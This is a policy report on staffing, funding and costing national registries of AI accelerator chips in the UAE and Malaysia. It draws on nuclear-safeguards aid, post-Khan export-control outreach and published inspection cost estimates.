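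Records help more than contracts do. FANR kept its correspondence with ENEC and the contractors about the construction license on one secure site, which impressed the IAEA's reviewers. But they also found that FANR could not yet collect all its documents on a subject in one file and had not decided how long to keep them. A chip registry should solve both problems before its first foreign inspector leaves. The next inspector needs to know, for example, that a tenant keeps spare accelerators in a warehouse across the road, or that a landlord's list always omits one hall.

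FANR has also assigned senior managers to mentor young employees, according to Aletihad. Some early recruits have risen to senior posts. Sara Al Saadi, who joined in 2010, now directs nuclear safety, according to World Utilities Congress' *Sara Al Saadi*.

### Competing with the data centers for staff

A chip registry would need people who know how data centers track and replace servers, and most of those people work for data centers. FANR had a similar problem with ENEC, which had about 720 Emiratis among its 1,200 employees while building the reactors, according to The National's *Emiratisation commitment*. The student program helped FANR compete with ENEC for recruits because the same government funded both employers and could keep their terms comparable. A chip authority would have to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and G42, whose pay the government does not set.

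Some movement between companies and the regulator is useful, because a former data-hall manager knows where people hide servers. But an inspector who hopes to be hired by a company may avoid annoying it. This risk applies to nationals too, and in the Gulf the large state-backed companies are attractive employers for them.

The UAE also has few locally trained people to draw on. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that about 15% of the country's AI talent was educated there, compared with more than 50% in Saudi Arabia and Singapore, nearly 70% in the United States and over 90% in Israel. The article credits the figure only to "one AI workforce report", so readers cannot check who was counted as AI talent or when the count was made. The figure also measures where people studied, not their nationality, so an Emirati with an American degree,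 like Al Kaabi, would count as educated abroad and an Indian who studied in Abu Dhabi as educated locally. It covers AI workers generally, while a registry mostly needs inspectors, accountants and data specialists. The estimate is still a reasonable sign that the UAE's AI industry depends on people who could work elsewhere.

The 2026 war gives foreign staff and contractors a reason to leave. Just Security argues that the conflict will make it harder to attract and keep skilled workers, and that the UAE is more exposed than Israel, where a non-profit group said many technology workers had sought to relocate. This is a plausible forecast rather than a measurement. FANR's latest staffing figure dates from February 2026, before the March strikes on data centers, so it doesn't show whether its foreign staff have left since.

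A registry is most likely to lose foreign staff during a war, which is also when it has the most work. By the time a military strike makes a recount necessary, employers or embassies may already have told foreign contractors to go home. The authority should therefore make sure that nationals can do an emergency count on their own, even if foreigners do most of the routine inspections.

### Malaysia's different problem

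Malaysia can staff a registry mostly with its own citizens. It has a large supply of engineers, and many already work in its electronics factories and data centers. Paying them enough will be harder, because the government has to compete with private employers at home and in Singapore, a short drive from the data centers in Johor. At roughly three ringgit to the Singapore dollar, a technician offered S$5,000 a month in Singapore would earn about RM15,000, far more than a junior engineer in the Malaysian civil service can expect.

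Foreign consultants would not solve this, since they cost even more. Malaysia could use license fees from the data centers to pay registry inspectors on a special scale. It could also recruit people who value a steady government job, such as customs officers and accountants, and train them in the technical work. These employees would be harder to intimidate in one respect, because they would not depend on a visa. But they would still work for a government that wants the data centers to succeed.

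### Safeguards that other countries use

*Cooling-off periods* make a regulator wait before joining a company he has overseen. Under American law, senior bank examiners cannot take pay from a bank they recently examined until a year after they leave the government. Such rules only delay the reward, and they make the regulator's job less attractive. A chip authority could compensate inspectors by paying them for that year. Gulf governments could enforce the rule by refusing an inspector a permit to work for the barred company, but he could still join it in another country.

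After the war in Bosnia, the 1995 Dayton agreement let the International Monetary Fund appoint the new central bank's first governor for a six-year term. The governor could not be a citizen of Bosnia or a neighboring country. A Bosnian took over in 2005, somewhat later than planned, and the currency kept its fixed exchange rate throughout. This addressed the main weakness of using foreign officials, because the local politicians who might want to remove the governor had not hired him. A Gulf state could similarly let an outside panel appoint its chief chip inspector for a single term.

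Fixed departure dates can force out foreign staff before anyone can replace them. After independence in 1966, Botswana resisted pressure to replace its expatriate civil servants before it had qualified citizens, and economists have cited this as one reason for its later success. A registry could combine the two approaches by setting a handover date for each post and appointing the national successor at least a year earlier. The two would inspect together, and the successor would lead the last few inspections while the foreigner watched.

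The UAE already grants some skilled foreigners ten-year visas that don't depend on an employer's sponsorship. Giving one to each foreign inspector would cost almost nothing. Inspectors could then report missing accelerators without having to leave the country if their employer retaliated.

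## Does donor-funded training last after the donors leave?

Malaysia and the Gulf states can afford to train their own inspectors or hire foreign ones. A poorer host, such as Indonesia, may need foreign governments to pay for courses, software and equipment, and those governments will eventually stop paying. Donors have financed nuclear accounting abroad since the early 1990s, which provides a long record of what happens after funding ends, but they have measured little of it.

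### Who pays for nuclear accounting abroad

A US law, *22 USC 3242*, requires the Energy Department to offer safeguards training to people from countries that have nuclear material for peaceful use or are likely to acquire it. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) does much of this work through the International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program (INSEP), which it runs with experts from US national laboratories.

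INSEP works with more than 40 countries and organizations, according to NNSA's *International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program*. Its experts review draft laws and procedures, teach courses, advise on information systems and inspections, and provide tools and equipment. Some courses prepare people to teach others, so that a country doesn't lose the skills when one official leaves. At one in South Korea, participants practiced identifying nuclear material with a handheld detector, according to the Department of Energy (2017). Indonesia has been a partner since 2004, and INSEP (2014) called it the program's most active safeguards partnership in Southeast Asia. The partners in 2014 also included Malaysia, Thailand and the UAE, so nuclear officials in several countries that now host AI chips have worked with the program. France and Japan were also on the list, so being a partner doesn't necessarily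 mean receiving aid.

NNSA wants its partners to send the IAEA "correct, complete, and timely declarations". That would be an excellent measure of success, but NNSA's description of the program gives no figures for it and no budget. One difficulty is that the IAEA keeps the declarations confidential. Costs are also hard to establish. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, wanted NNSA to estimate the lifetime cost of its nonproliferation programs. NNSA replied that the nature of the work made this difficult, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nonproliferation Programs Hard to Price Out, NNSA Tells GAO* (2017).

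Donors mostly report their activities. NNSA, for example, announced that it had held a regional safeguards workshop in Kuala Lumpur with Malaysia's nuclear regulator, and named 13 participating countries. As with COMPASS, the number of countries taking part does not show whether their accounts improved. In a conference abstract, *Innovations in DOE/NNSA's International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program*, Karyn Durbin of NNSA called INSEP "much more than a training program" and said its work should make IAEA safeguards more effective. Whether it does so is the right test, but that is hard to judge for a single workshop.

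The European Union has budgeted €300 million for 2021 to 2027 for nuclear safety abroad, which covers reactor safety, radioactive waste and safeguards. It pays for advice to regulators, training and equipment, and Ukraine is a major recipient. The EU's rules for the previous program included, as a measure of results, the number and importance of the problems that IAEA safeguards reports identified in partner countries. This is more useful than attendance, but chip donors would have no such reports to count. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2006 that few of the EU aid projects it had sampled in Russia produced lasting results, but it was judging general aid, so its finding is only indirect evidence about nuclear accounts.

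Japan opened a training center in 2010 at Tokai, within its atomic energy agency, and South Korea opened one in 2014 in Daejeon, under its nuclear control agency. Both teach nuclear accounting and security to officials from other countries, particularly in Asia, and they mostly report on courses held and people trained. Trainees have to persuade their ministries to change procedures after they return home, and the centers have no power over whether the ministries do so.

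### The largest test

Russia inherited an estimated 600 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from the Soviet Union. Soviet sites had relied on watching their workers and punishing them severely, and Russian facilities generally tracked their material on paper. Starting in 1993, the US Energy Department spent more than $1 billion over two decades to improve security and accounting in Russia, paying for fences, alarms, seals, measuring equipment, databases and training.

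GAO audited this work repeatedly. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) is based on an analysis of program documents and visits to four Russian sites. Rosatom, the Russian atomic energy agency, refused the auditors access to the facilities it controlled, so they saw only civilian, educational and research institutes, which were probably easier to work with than the weapons sites.

In the auditors' most telling example, the Energy Department finished upgrades at an unnamed site in 1998 without a specific plan for maintaining them. Russia then kept American officials out from 1999 through 2002. When they returned, they found the equipment in a "severe state of disrepair", and the department had to spend about $800,000 on repairs.

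Maintenance was also a large cost elsewhere. In 2007 the department expected to spend about $98 million to finish its upgrades at 210 buildings in Russia and other countries, and another $438 million by 2013 on training, warranties, spare parts and other help to keep the upgrades working. Managers at three of the four institutes that GAO visited worried about paying for maintenance after American money ended. In 2001, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* had asked the department to estimate what the systems would cost to run and whether the sites could afford them.

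#### Counting buildings

The department measured its progress by the number of buildings it had "secured", which was 175 by the end of September 2006. GAO found that 51 of them, or 29%, were still waiting for part of the work. The department counted a building as soon as it had rapid upgrades, such as bricked-up windows, stronger doors and a rule that two people must be present when anyone handled nuclear material. Computerized inventories and bar codes usually came later, so some buildings reported as secure might still have had no modern accounts. The department had also counted two power plants, in Lithuania and Ukraine, that had never held weapons-usable material.

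NNSA changed the measure within months, as GAO (2007) noted when it followed up on its recommendations. A donor funding chip registries could easily repeat the mistake by counting each country as soon as it installed the software, before it had taken its opening inventory.

#### Training and the national database

The Americans also trained inspectors and built Russia a national database that recorded how much nuclear material each facility held and tracked movements between facilities. The database cost $29 million, and 21 organizations were reporting to it by 2006. It was a real change from paper records and is the part of the program most like a chip registry. But the number of organizations reporting does not show whether their entries matched the material they held.

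By the same year, 980 Russians had attended inspection courses, although the program aimed for a permanent group of only about 125 trained inspectors. The difference might mean that many trainees left, or that people from other jobs took the courses and some attended more than one. GAO did not report how many remained in inspection work, so it is unclear how well the largest program of its kind retained the people it trained.

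### What remained after 2014

The Americans planned to keep helping until January 2018, but Russia ended nearly all cooperation in December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Ukraine. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told PRI (2015) that it had become politically impossible in Russia to present the country as weak and in need of American help. In a later essay, he added that Russia could pay for its own nuclear security and did not want Americans visiting its most sensitive sites.

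The sites were in better shape by then than a few years earlier. American project teams had rated 25 sites on seven elements, including whether a site ran its own training, planned for replacement costs and tested its systems. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) compared the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, with those GAO had reported in 2010. High ratings had increased by about half and low ones had fallen by about half, with the most improvement in organizing and planning the work. This is some of the best evidence that the help built lasting skills, but the raters belonged to the program they were rating, and many low scores remained.

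American teams lost access to the sites when the cooperation stopped, and Russia refused GAO's request for interviews, so the auditors relied on old documents and on American officials, laboratory staff and six outside experts. These people believed that Russia had improved its regulations since 2014 and was paying for some security, but they disagreed about whether it was paying enough. They could not say whether sites obeyed the regulations, and they thought the fines for breaking them were negligible.

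The outside experts expected fences and guards to survive better than protection against theft by employees. Site managers preferred to spend money on keeping intruders out, and one expert warned that sites relying on guards might neglect their accounting. This is an informed guess, but it fits what Bunn and Kovchegin (2018) write in *Nuclear Security in Russia* about security having to compete for money with an organization's other goals. It is also discouraging for chip registries, because accounting is supposed to catch employees or tenants who sell servers. Lapses in accounting are harder to notice than a broken gate, and a ministry can go years without realizing that nobody has reconciled the serial numbers.

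### Thirty years of help to Uzbekistan

Whether training lasted is easier to judge in Uzbekistan than in Russia because foreign experts never lost contact with Uzbekistan for long. After the Soviet Union broke up, Uzbekistan had a research reactor at the Institute of Nuclear Physics near Tashkent and a much smaller one at a facility called Foton. Both had highly enriched uranium.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Sweden began work at the institute in June 1995. The Americans and British handled physical protection, and the Australians and Swedes handled material control and accounting. They finished the first phase in August 1996. After the attacks of September 2001, the Energy Department paid for new fencing and sensors, which were ready a year later, and the State Department added about $600,000 for cameras and lights. The Energy Department upgraded Foton in the first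 five months of 2005. It spent $4.4 million in Uzbekistan through September 2006, and then planned further training and extended warranties. Since most of the American work was physical protection, that figure is a poor guide to the price of an accounting system.

Uzbekistan later took part in the COMPASS pilot. In April 2026 its officials went to Vienna for a week of consultations with the IAEA, NNSA, INSEP and experts from American laboratories. According to the Committee for Industrial, Radiation, and Nuclear Safety's *Nuclear Material Safeguards* (2026), they analyzed regulations, assessed accounting and control, and agreed to develop a national glossary and training curricula. They also wanted to improve the country's reporting to the IAEA.

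Uzbekistan, which has two research reactors, still needed foreign help with a glossary 31 years after donors arrived. Its growing needs may partly explain this. It is preparing for its first nuclear power plant, which Rosatom is to build, and its accounts will soon have to cover far more material. But it is striking that curricula were still on the agenda in 2026, because a country needs them to train its next generation of staff without donors.

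Donors have continued to help Uzbekistan, so nobody can say how well it would keep its accounts without them. For years the IAEA has drawn the same broader conclusion for Uzbekistan that it first drew for the UAE in 2023, so the country's accounts have been good enough to satisfy inspectors. Uzbek officials deserve as much credit for this as the donors, and the conclusion does not show how many reports arrived late or needed correction.

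The most lasting achievement may be that Uzbekistan has a smaller amount of dangerous material to account for, because protecting uranium that has left the country doesn't depend on anyone maintaining cameras in Tashkent. In 2006 the Energy Department announced that 63 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, in spent fuel, had gone back to Russia. Foton's fuel followed in 2015.

### Activities and results

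The table separates what donors counted from what a finance minister deciding whether to copy them would want to know.

| Help | What donors or auditors counted | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection courses in Russia | 980 people attended | How many stayed, and what errors they found |
| Support for inspections in Russia | 83 inspections | Whether sites resolved the discrepancies |
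| Russia's national database | 21 organizations reporting | Whether the records matched physical counts |
| New Russian regulations | 67 in force by 2006, about a third of those planned | Whether sites obeyed them |
| Consultations with Uzbekistan in 2026 | Agreement on a glossary and curricula | Whether reports became more punctual |

None of these figures measures a result. The IAEA is best placed to provide one that does, since it knows when each state's reports arrive and what its inspectors find. It could publish the total number of late or corrected reports from the COMPASS states before and after the program, without naming any of them.

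A chip donor could do this more easily, because accelerators have serial numbers. Before the training starts, a host could pick 300 servers from the sellers' lists and record how many it finds where the registry lists them. Repeating the check a year after the donor leaves would cost little and would show whether the accounts were still as accurate.

### Where the help lasted

In Russia, help with rules lasted longer than help with equipment. When most projects closed in 2014, NNSA kept working with Rostekhnadzor, the regulator of civilian nuclear sites, and gave technical support on 11 regulations. NNSA considered this a cost-sharing exchange rather than aid, which kept it within American law and made it easier for Russia to accept. The work was also part of the regulator's ordinary duties, so it did not depend on a foreign project office. Writing reporting rules for a chip registry would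 be a similar task and, unlike equipment, would not require spare parts.

Donated equipment lasted only if the recipient wanted it and could legally use it. In 2002 the Energy Department bought cameras that would let Russian officials check whether site staff were following security procedures, without first getting Rosatom's agreement to install them. Rosatom refused, and 367 cameras went into storage. Storing them had cost about $270,000 by 2006. Five sites outside Rosatom's control installed the system. At eight other sites, donated measuring equipment lacked Russian certification, so the government might refuse to maintain it. Donors should therefore get a host's approval for registry software, including from its security and procurement offices, before paying for it.

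Regular return visits also helped the improvements last. Uzbekistan had them, with new work in 2002 and 2005. In Belarus, the Americans finished upgrades at one institute in December 1997, but US sanctions then prevented further work. When a team visited in June 2003, it found several deficiencies that needed immediate attention. The United States later tried to resume work through an international science center, but Belarus suspended the project for a time because it worried about sharing information with foreigners. A donor that supports chip accounting and might impose sanctions on the host should arrange for another country to take over the visits if it does.

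Someone local also had to have the money to continue after the donors left. One expert told GAO that Russian sites with their own income, for instance from selling medical isotopes, were better able to pay for security. A registry that collected license fees from data centers would have the same advantage.

In Ukraine, NNSA's office for radioactive sources now uses 47 yes/no questions about a country and 38 about each site to judge whether they can manage alone, according to GAO's *Ukraine* (2025). The questions cover whether the country has a national register of sources, whether inspectors can arrive unannounced and whether the site has begun paying costs that the donor used to cover. A chip donor could use them almost unchanged. NNSA has already handed over some work, including data management for radiation sensors. It gave Ukraine 30 three-year software licenses for this in about November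 2024, and someone will have to pay to renew them in 2027. GAO found that NNSA had no written plans for handing over the rest. Officials blamed the uncertainty of the war and said the agencies they work with under martial law are not the ones that would do the job in peacetime.

The states that did best also had reasons of their own to keep accounts. Kazakhstan received $45 million in American help through September 2006, and it has a uranium industry that depends on foreign customers' trust. Its officials still meet regularly about nuclear accounting. In April 2026 a national working group on IAEA safeguards discussed the accounting and control of material at two research reactors and scheduled another meeting for October, according to the National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan's *Latest meeting of the working group on the application of IAEA safeguards* (2026). South Korea and the UAE, both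 INSEP partners in 2014, now train or advise other countries. They had nuclear plants to run and money to spend, so donors can't take much of the credit. A poorer chip host would need a comparable motive, and it might find one if its tax office or electricity planners used the registry every month and complained when the figures were wrong.

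## Did export-control outreach teach trading hubs to track sensitive goods?

Most of the aid described so far dealt with material inside buildings, but a chip can also disappear before it reaches a data center, in a port or in a free zone, an area where companies can import and re-export goods without paying duty. The nearest precedent is the help foreign governments gave Dubai and Malaysia after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had used both places for his black market in nuclear technology.

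### What the two hubs missed

Khan's associates reportedly met Iranian officials in Dubai in 1987 and offered them drawings, equipment and up to 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In the mid-1990s B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan based in Dubai, allegedly sent two containers of centrifuge parts from there to Iran for $3 million. In 2002 and 2003 a Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering, sent four shipments of centrifuge parts, meant for Libya, to a Dubai trading company. Western governments seized five containers of the parts at sea in October 2003. The Wisconsin Project, an American research group, lists these cases in its *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*.

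Neither hub stopped the shipments. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on exporting such parts, and Dubai had none on re-exporting them. Dunne (2012), in *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates*, adds that foreigners could easily set up companies in the free zones, which were close to customers in Iran and Pakistan. Malaysia could have seen metal parts being exported to a Dubai trader, and Dubai could have seen them being re-exported to Libya, but neither would have seen the whole route.

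### How the laws came about

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to control goods that could help make weapons of mass destruction. That December the UAE told the UN that it would finish a draft law very soon, but the law took almost three more years.

The UAE drafted its export-control law under the threat of US trade restrictions. In February 2007 BIS proposed Country Group C, a list of "destinations of diversion concern" that would face extra license requirements, and made clear that it had the UAE in mind. Two weeks later the UAE's economy minister said she was "very confident" that her country would stay off the list because of a law it was writing with the US Commerce Department, according to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007). After the cabinet approved the draft, Washington decided not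 to list the UAE, according to a press report quoted by Export Law Blog.

The Emiratis modeled their strategic-goods provisions on Singapore's law because they saw both countries as regional trading hubs, according to a US diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *Successful US-UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop*. American workshops had helped with the discussions.

The UAE's president issued the law in August 2007, and the government amended it 14 times within about a year, which Dunne takes as a sign that the government may have rushed. The law referred to an attached table of strategic goods, but no table was attached, and in early 2012 the government still had not published one or adopted the regulations for issuing permits. Dunne thinks the nuclear energy program, which began in 2008, did more than the American threat to get a working system started. The UAE needed to convince reactor suppliers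 that dual-use goods would not leak to its neighbors, and in 2009 it set up a committee and an executive office to run the controls.

Malaysia took longer. Its government had long regarded export controls as bad for growth, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security. Officials later accepted drafting help from an American aid program, and parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in 2010. The trade ministry's *Strategic Trade Act 2010* presents the act as a duty under Resolution 1540, but the resolution had already bound Malaysia for six years, so it does not explain the timing. Prime Minister Najib Razak, who took office in 2009, wanted better relations with Washington, and the law gave him something to show President Obama at a nuclear security summit in April 2010.

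Washington has since used trade terms in a similar way. A late 2025 trade agreement with the United States obliged Malaysia to mirror American restrictions aimed at "shared threats", according to *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II* (Yin, 2025). Yin, a Malaysian researcher, worried that such terms would erode the government's freedom to set its own policy.

### The American program

The aid program that helped Malaysia was the US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) program. It trains border and law enforcement officers to detect, investigate and prosecute illegal transfers and provides equipment for ports of entry, according to OMB's federal program inventory entry, *Export Control and Related Border Security*.

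EXBS has typically started by scoring a country's export-control system with a questionnaire of several hundred items. Specialists expect such a system to include a legal framework, licensing, enforcement and contact with industry. The scores show where the country needs help, and repeating the questionnaire shows whether anything has changed. Some Central European countries scored well enough that the United States stopped most of its export-control aid to them.

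The help then addresses those gaps. Lawyers comment on draft laws and point officials to foreign models. EXBS has offered licensing software called Tracker, which records each application and sends it to the ministries that must comment. Customs officers take courses on recognizing controlled goods, some taught by experts from American nuclear laboratories. Some projects are small. The State Department's *Advancing Existing Baltics IT Tools for Customs* offered up to $234,074 for a year's work on customs software.

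In the years before 2025, EXBS had roughly $60 million a year for more than 60 countries, or about $1 million each. Its current size is unclear. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of foreign aid, and the State Department then paused most security and development assistance, though some programs resumed (Congressional Research Service, *The Trump Administration's Foreign Assistance Review*, 2025). DiNanno (2026), the under secretary responsible for arms control, told the Senate that the programs he oversees expected to spend almost $9 billion of the 2025 aid budget. That total includes programs far larger than EXBS, so it doesn't show whether export-control training has recovered. A host that wants American help with chips should ask for a written budget covering several years.

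### European and Japanese help

The European Union runs a similar program, now called Partner-to-Partner, in which officials from member states advise their counterparts. It sent experts to the UAE in November 2006 and hosted Emirati officials in Germany in 2008. Activity then paused and resumed in September 2010, after the UAE had created an office for the program to work with. The four main events in 2011 were a licensing workshop, a legal seminar, a study visit to Britain and Germany, and a workshop on risk management. Emirati officials told Dunne that they wanted more, including something like a consultancy service, which the program was not set up to provide.

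Since 1993, Japan has hosted the annual Asian Export Control Seminar in Tokyo, where officials from across the region compare laws and cases. The seminar costs little and keeps officials in touch, but a country cannot get its draft regulations reviewed or its database fixed there.

### Evidence of effect

The Wisconsin Project's chronology lists five times that Emirati authorities stopped sensitive cargo after the 2007 law, all between March 2008 and July 2009. The cargo included aluminum tubes from Malaysia, which had no comprehensive export law at the time, and a North Korean military shipment bound for Iran. In one case, the authorities acted on American intelligence. The chronology continues to 2017 and lists no later seizures, though it would miss any that the UAE kept secret.

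Prosecutions are less encouraging. The chronology records many convictions and guilty pleas for sending goods through the UAE, but most were in American courts and none were in an Emirati court. Several cases involved computers. Between 2008 and 2012, an Iranian company used two Dubai subsidiaries to obtain American computer equipment, and all three companies pleaded guilty in 2013 to charges involving more than $30 million in components. In another case, two men falsely declared the UAE as the destination for $12 million of computer equipment that Dubai freight companies forwarded to Iran. Smugglers could use the same method for AI servers.

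Official announcements also need checking. In June 2010 the press reported that the UAE had shut down more than 40 companies that dealt illegally in dual-use equipment and laundered money. Dunne found that the authorities had actually closed 41 bank accounts, under rules on money laundering and terrorist finance rather than the export-control law. Those rules, along with the power to cancel visas and business licenses, let the UAE act before its permit system worked.

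The number of permits issued is limited evidence, because exporters in Malaysia must themselves declare that their goods are controlled, as MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010* explains. An increase shows that more of the honest companies know the rule.

The best-known independent ranking is the Peddling Peril Index, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. It ranks about 200 countries and territories on more than 100 indicators, according to Comsure's *The Peddling Peril Index* (2025). The contents of Institute for Science and International Security's *The Peddling Peril Index for 2023/2024* show five main criteria:

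- international commitments
- legislation
- ability to monitor and detect strategic trade
- ability to prevent the financing of weapons programs
- adequacy of enforcement

The index also sorts countries into three tiers and ranks each tier separately. A government can improve its standing on the first two criteria by signing treaties and passing laws, and outreach programs help with both. Enforcement is harder to judge from public sources because governments rarely publish what their customs officers miss. A high rank is therefore better evidence that a country has good laws than that it prevents sensitive goods from being diverted.

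Audits have not answered the question either. GAO concluded in 2007 that American agencies needed better data on what their aid for fighting nuclear smuggling networks had achieved.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and Europe banned sales of many electronics to Russia, but the UAE did not. Its exports of electronic components to Russia rose about sevenfold that year, to nearly $300 million, according to customs data compiled by the Free Russia Foundation, an advocacy group. Much of this trade probably broke no Emirati law, because Russia can veto UN sanctions against itself and the Western bans did not bind the UAE. The UAE profited from other countries' restrictions, but the figures are weak evidence of whether its officers could have enforced an Emirati ban.

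The US government still finds problems in the UAE. In September 2025 BIS added 32 entities to its Entity List, some of them listed under the UAE, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), which covers export controls.

### Ability and willingness

Supporters of outreach can point out that both countries went from having no comprehensive controls to having a law, an office and trained staff. Malaysia's chip directive of July 2025 is good evidence for their view. The government could issue it quickly because the 2010 act had already created a controller, a secretariat and a catch-all clause. Without the act, parliament would have had to pass a law first.

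Skeptics can reply that the hubs enforced the rules only when it suited them. Iran took 17% of the UAE's re-exports in 2010, so a broad crackdown would have hurt Dubai's merchants. In 2006 the United States asked the UAE to inspect a container of American aluminum on its way to Iran. The UAE refused because the container was only in transit, and suggested that American ships intercept it in the Gulf instead. The UAE had a reasonable case, since the aluminum was not on any international control list and the Americans had not shown that it was for weapons. Dunne considers the episode an attempt to make the UAE enforce purely American rules.

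In 2011 the UAE made the same distinction. Its authorities detained and sent back goods that came directly from the United States in breach of American controls, but normally let goods continue if they came through a third country. Several large EU countries did much the same. That practice would matter a great deal for AI servers, because many never pass through the United States.

The record suggests that outreach helped the hubs enforce rules they had accepted, but did not make them accept rules that reduced their trade. Restrictions on AI chips are mostly American and no UN resolution backs them, so a host's customs officers will probably enforce them reliably only if the host writes them into its own law. The UAE's relations with Washington have become much closer. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* reports that when BIS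 raised the country's status in July 2026, it cited cooperation against Iran and the presence of an American export control officer. Neither of these shows how often Emirati customs catches restricted goods.

Tighter controls in one hub can also push smuggling into others. European and Emirati officials told Dunne that as the UAE tightened its controls, smugglers shifted to other Gulf states with weaker ones. If Malaysia starts checking chip imports strictly, its neighbors should expect more chip smuggling.

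### What chip accounting could borrow

The UAE's missing table shows why a host should publish its list of controlled goods at the same time as the law. Chips need a much shorter list than nuclear and missile technology, but it still has to match the codes that importers enter on customs forms. An AI server and an ordinary one can share a tariff code, so the form needs an extra field for the product model.

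Copying the existing international lists may not be enough. According to the International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*, the UAE follows the lists of the main export-control groups. The United States sets its own thresholds for AI chips, so an accelerator that needs an American license may not be on an Emirati list.

Malaysia already has licensing staff who could learn to handle chips. *Interagency information sharing and risk profiling* (2019), by Malaysia's Strategic Trade Secretariat, explains that specialist agencies handle permits for their own fields, with the communications commission covering telecommunications and electronics. The commission also enforces the Strategic Trade Act, along with customs, the police and the maritime agency. It would be a sensible place for experts who can tell one AI chip from another.

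Customs targeting may be the most useful practice to copy. In 2007 the UAE decided to build a database for checking companies, people and goods, and it later planned to link the customs systems of all seven emirates with permits and business registrations. No other country had combined all of these, according to Dunne. Germany, Sweden and Britain could automatically check an export declaration against its license, and such a link can also deduct each shipment from the quantity allowed. If a company with a permit for 1,024 accelerators shipped 512 on each of three days, an officer who saw only the paper permit would find it valid every time, but a linked system would stop the third shipment.

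Dunne also proposed that European governments send the UAE the name of the Emirati buyer whenever a company applied for an export license, and notify it before the goods arrived. The UAE could then check the buyer beforehand. Emirati officials had asked for this information, but in late 2011 no EU country was sharing it regularly.

Some of the port security aid would not help with chips. American customs officers in Dubai screened cargo bound for the United States, and another program detected radioactive material, so neither would catch accelerators on their way to China.

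### Goods that stay

As Malaysia's export permits show, an office that deals with chips only when they leave cannot account for the ones that stay.

The UAE has gone further than most. Its *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation* (2021) requires a permit to import listed goods, including into free zones. Dunne had warned that import permits would fail if the buyer could pass the goods to another local company, which could then export them. The law requires a permit holder to get a new permit before passing the goods to anyone else. The detailed rules followed in 2024, according to ATB Legal's *UAE Sanctions and Export Controls*.

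| Event | Malaysia's 2010 act | UAE's 2021 law |
|---|---|---|
| Import | No permit | Permit |
| Sale to another company in the country | No permit | New permit |
| Export | Permit for listed goods; AI chips since the 2025 directive | Permit |
| Regular count of stock | Not required | Not required |
| Scrapping | Not required | Not required |

The UAE could calculate a book inventory for any chips on its control list by adding up import permits and subtracting exports. That figure would include chips that were permitted but never imported and chips that were later scrapped, and it would leave out chips that arrived before they were listed. Without a physical count, nobody would know how far off it was.

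The UAE may be able to start counting AI chips without a new law. Permit holders must keep the records that the regulations specify and give the authority any information it requests about a permit and its use, so the authority could ask each of them for an annual list of serial numbers. A court can fine a company up to 2 million dirhams (about $545,000) for an offense under the law, which is roughly the price of 20 H100s. A company hiding 300 chips would still be better off paying the fine, so the authority would have to rely on its power to revoke permits and close businesses.

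## How many people, with what skills, at what cost?

Asking companies for a yearly list of serial numbers costs a government almost nothing, but people then have to compare the lists with sellers' invoices, visit the sites and investigate any discrepancies. For Malaysia's 55 operating data centers, this might take about 40 people and $3.5 million a year. The estimate is illustrative, and a ministry could substitute better assumptions.

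### Published estimates

The most detailed public costing is CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They proposed that BIS keep a registry of exported AI chips and make owners mail in randomly chosen ones for inspection. They assumed that one million controlled chips were abroad, and they wanted a 90% chance of noticing if 10,000 had been smuggled:

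checks needed = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − missing ÷ stock)

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 229

Repeating this every six months takes about 460 checks a year, rounded to 500 in the estimate. The budget covers three staff at a central office and one in each of 30 American commercial offices abroad. Each post would cost $300,000, roughly twice the average BIS salary, to allow for office space and other overheads. The budget also includes $800,000 a year for spare chips to lend to owners, $120,000 for equipment and $200 per check.

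The total is about $10.9 million a year for 500 checks and $11.8 million for 5,000, so the cost per check falls from about $22,000 to $2,400. Fist and Grunewald say the program could inspect 30,000 chips a year for $10 million to $12 million. But at $200 each, those checks alone would cost $6 million, bringing the total to nearly $17 million.

A host state could do without the 30 offices, but it would need to check a much larger share of its chips. At the CNAS rate of one chip in 2,000 each year, inspectors would examine about 12 accelerators from a data center with 23,294 in its records. If 54 were missing, the inspectors would have about a 3% chance of noticing.

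In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald and his colleagues estimate the cost of a different arrangement, in which importers hire private inspection firms that BIS accredits. They estimate that 70 site inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of any one chip within six months, if inspectors visit large sites more often. That would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to supervise the firms.

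These figures imply about $3,000 per inspection, which would pay for a short visit by one or two people. The estimate seems to assume that a visit to the right site will reveal the missing chip. But the inspectors would compare the number of servers with what they expected and look closely at a few, so they would probably notice a missing rack but not a single accelerator taken from a server. Grunewald worked on both estimates, so their similar scale is weaker evidence than if separate teams had agreed.

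*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* roughly estimates that inspecting advanced chips to verify a worldwide agreement on AI development would cost about as much as IAEA verification or less. The IAEA spends well over $100 million a year on safeguards, and a worldwide agreement is a bigger job than one country's chip accounts, so the estimate is only a loose upper limit for a single state.

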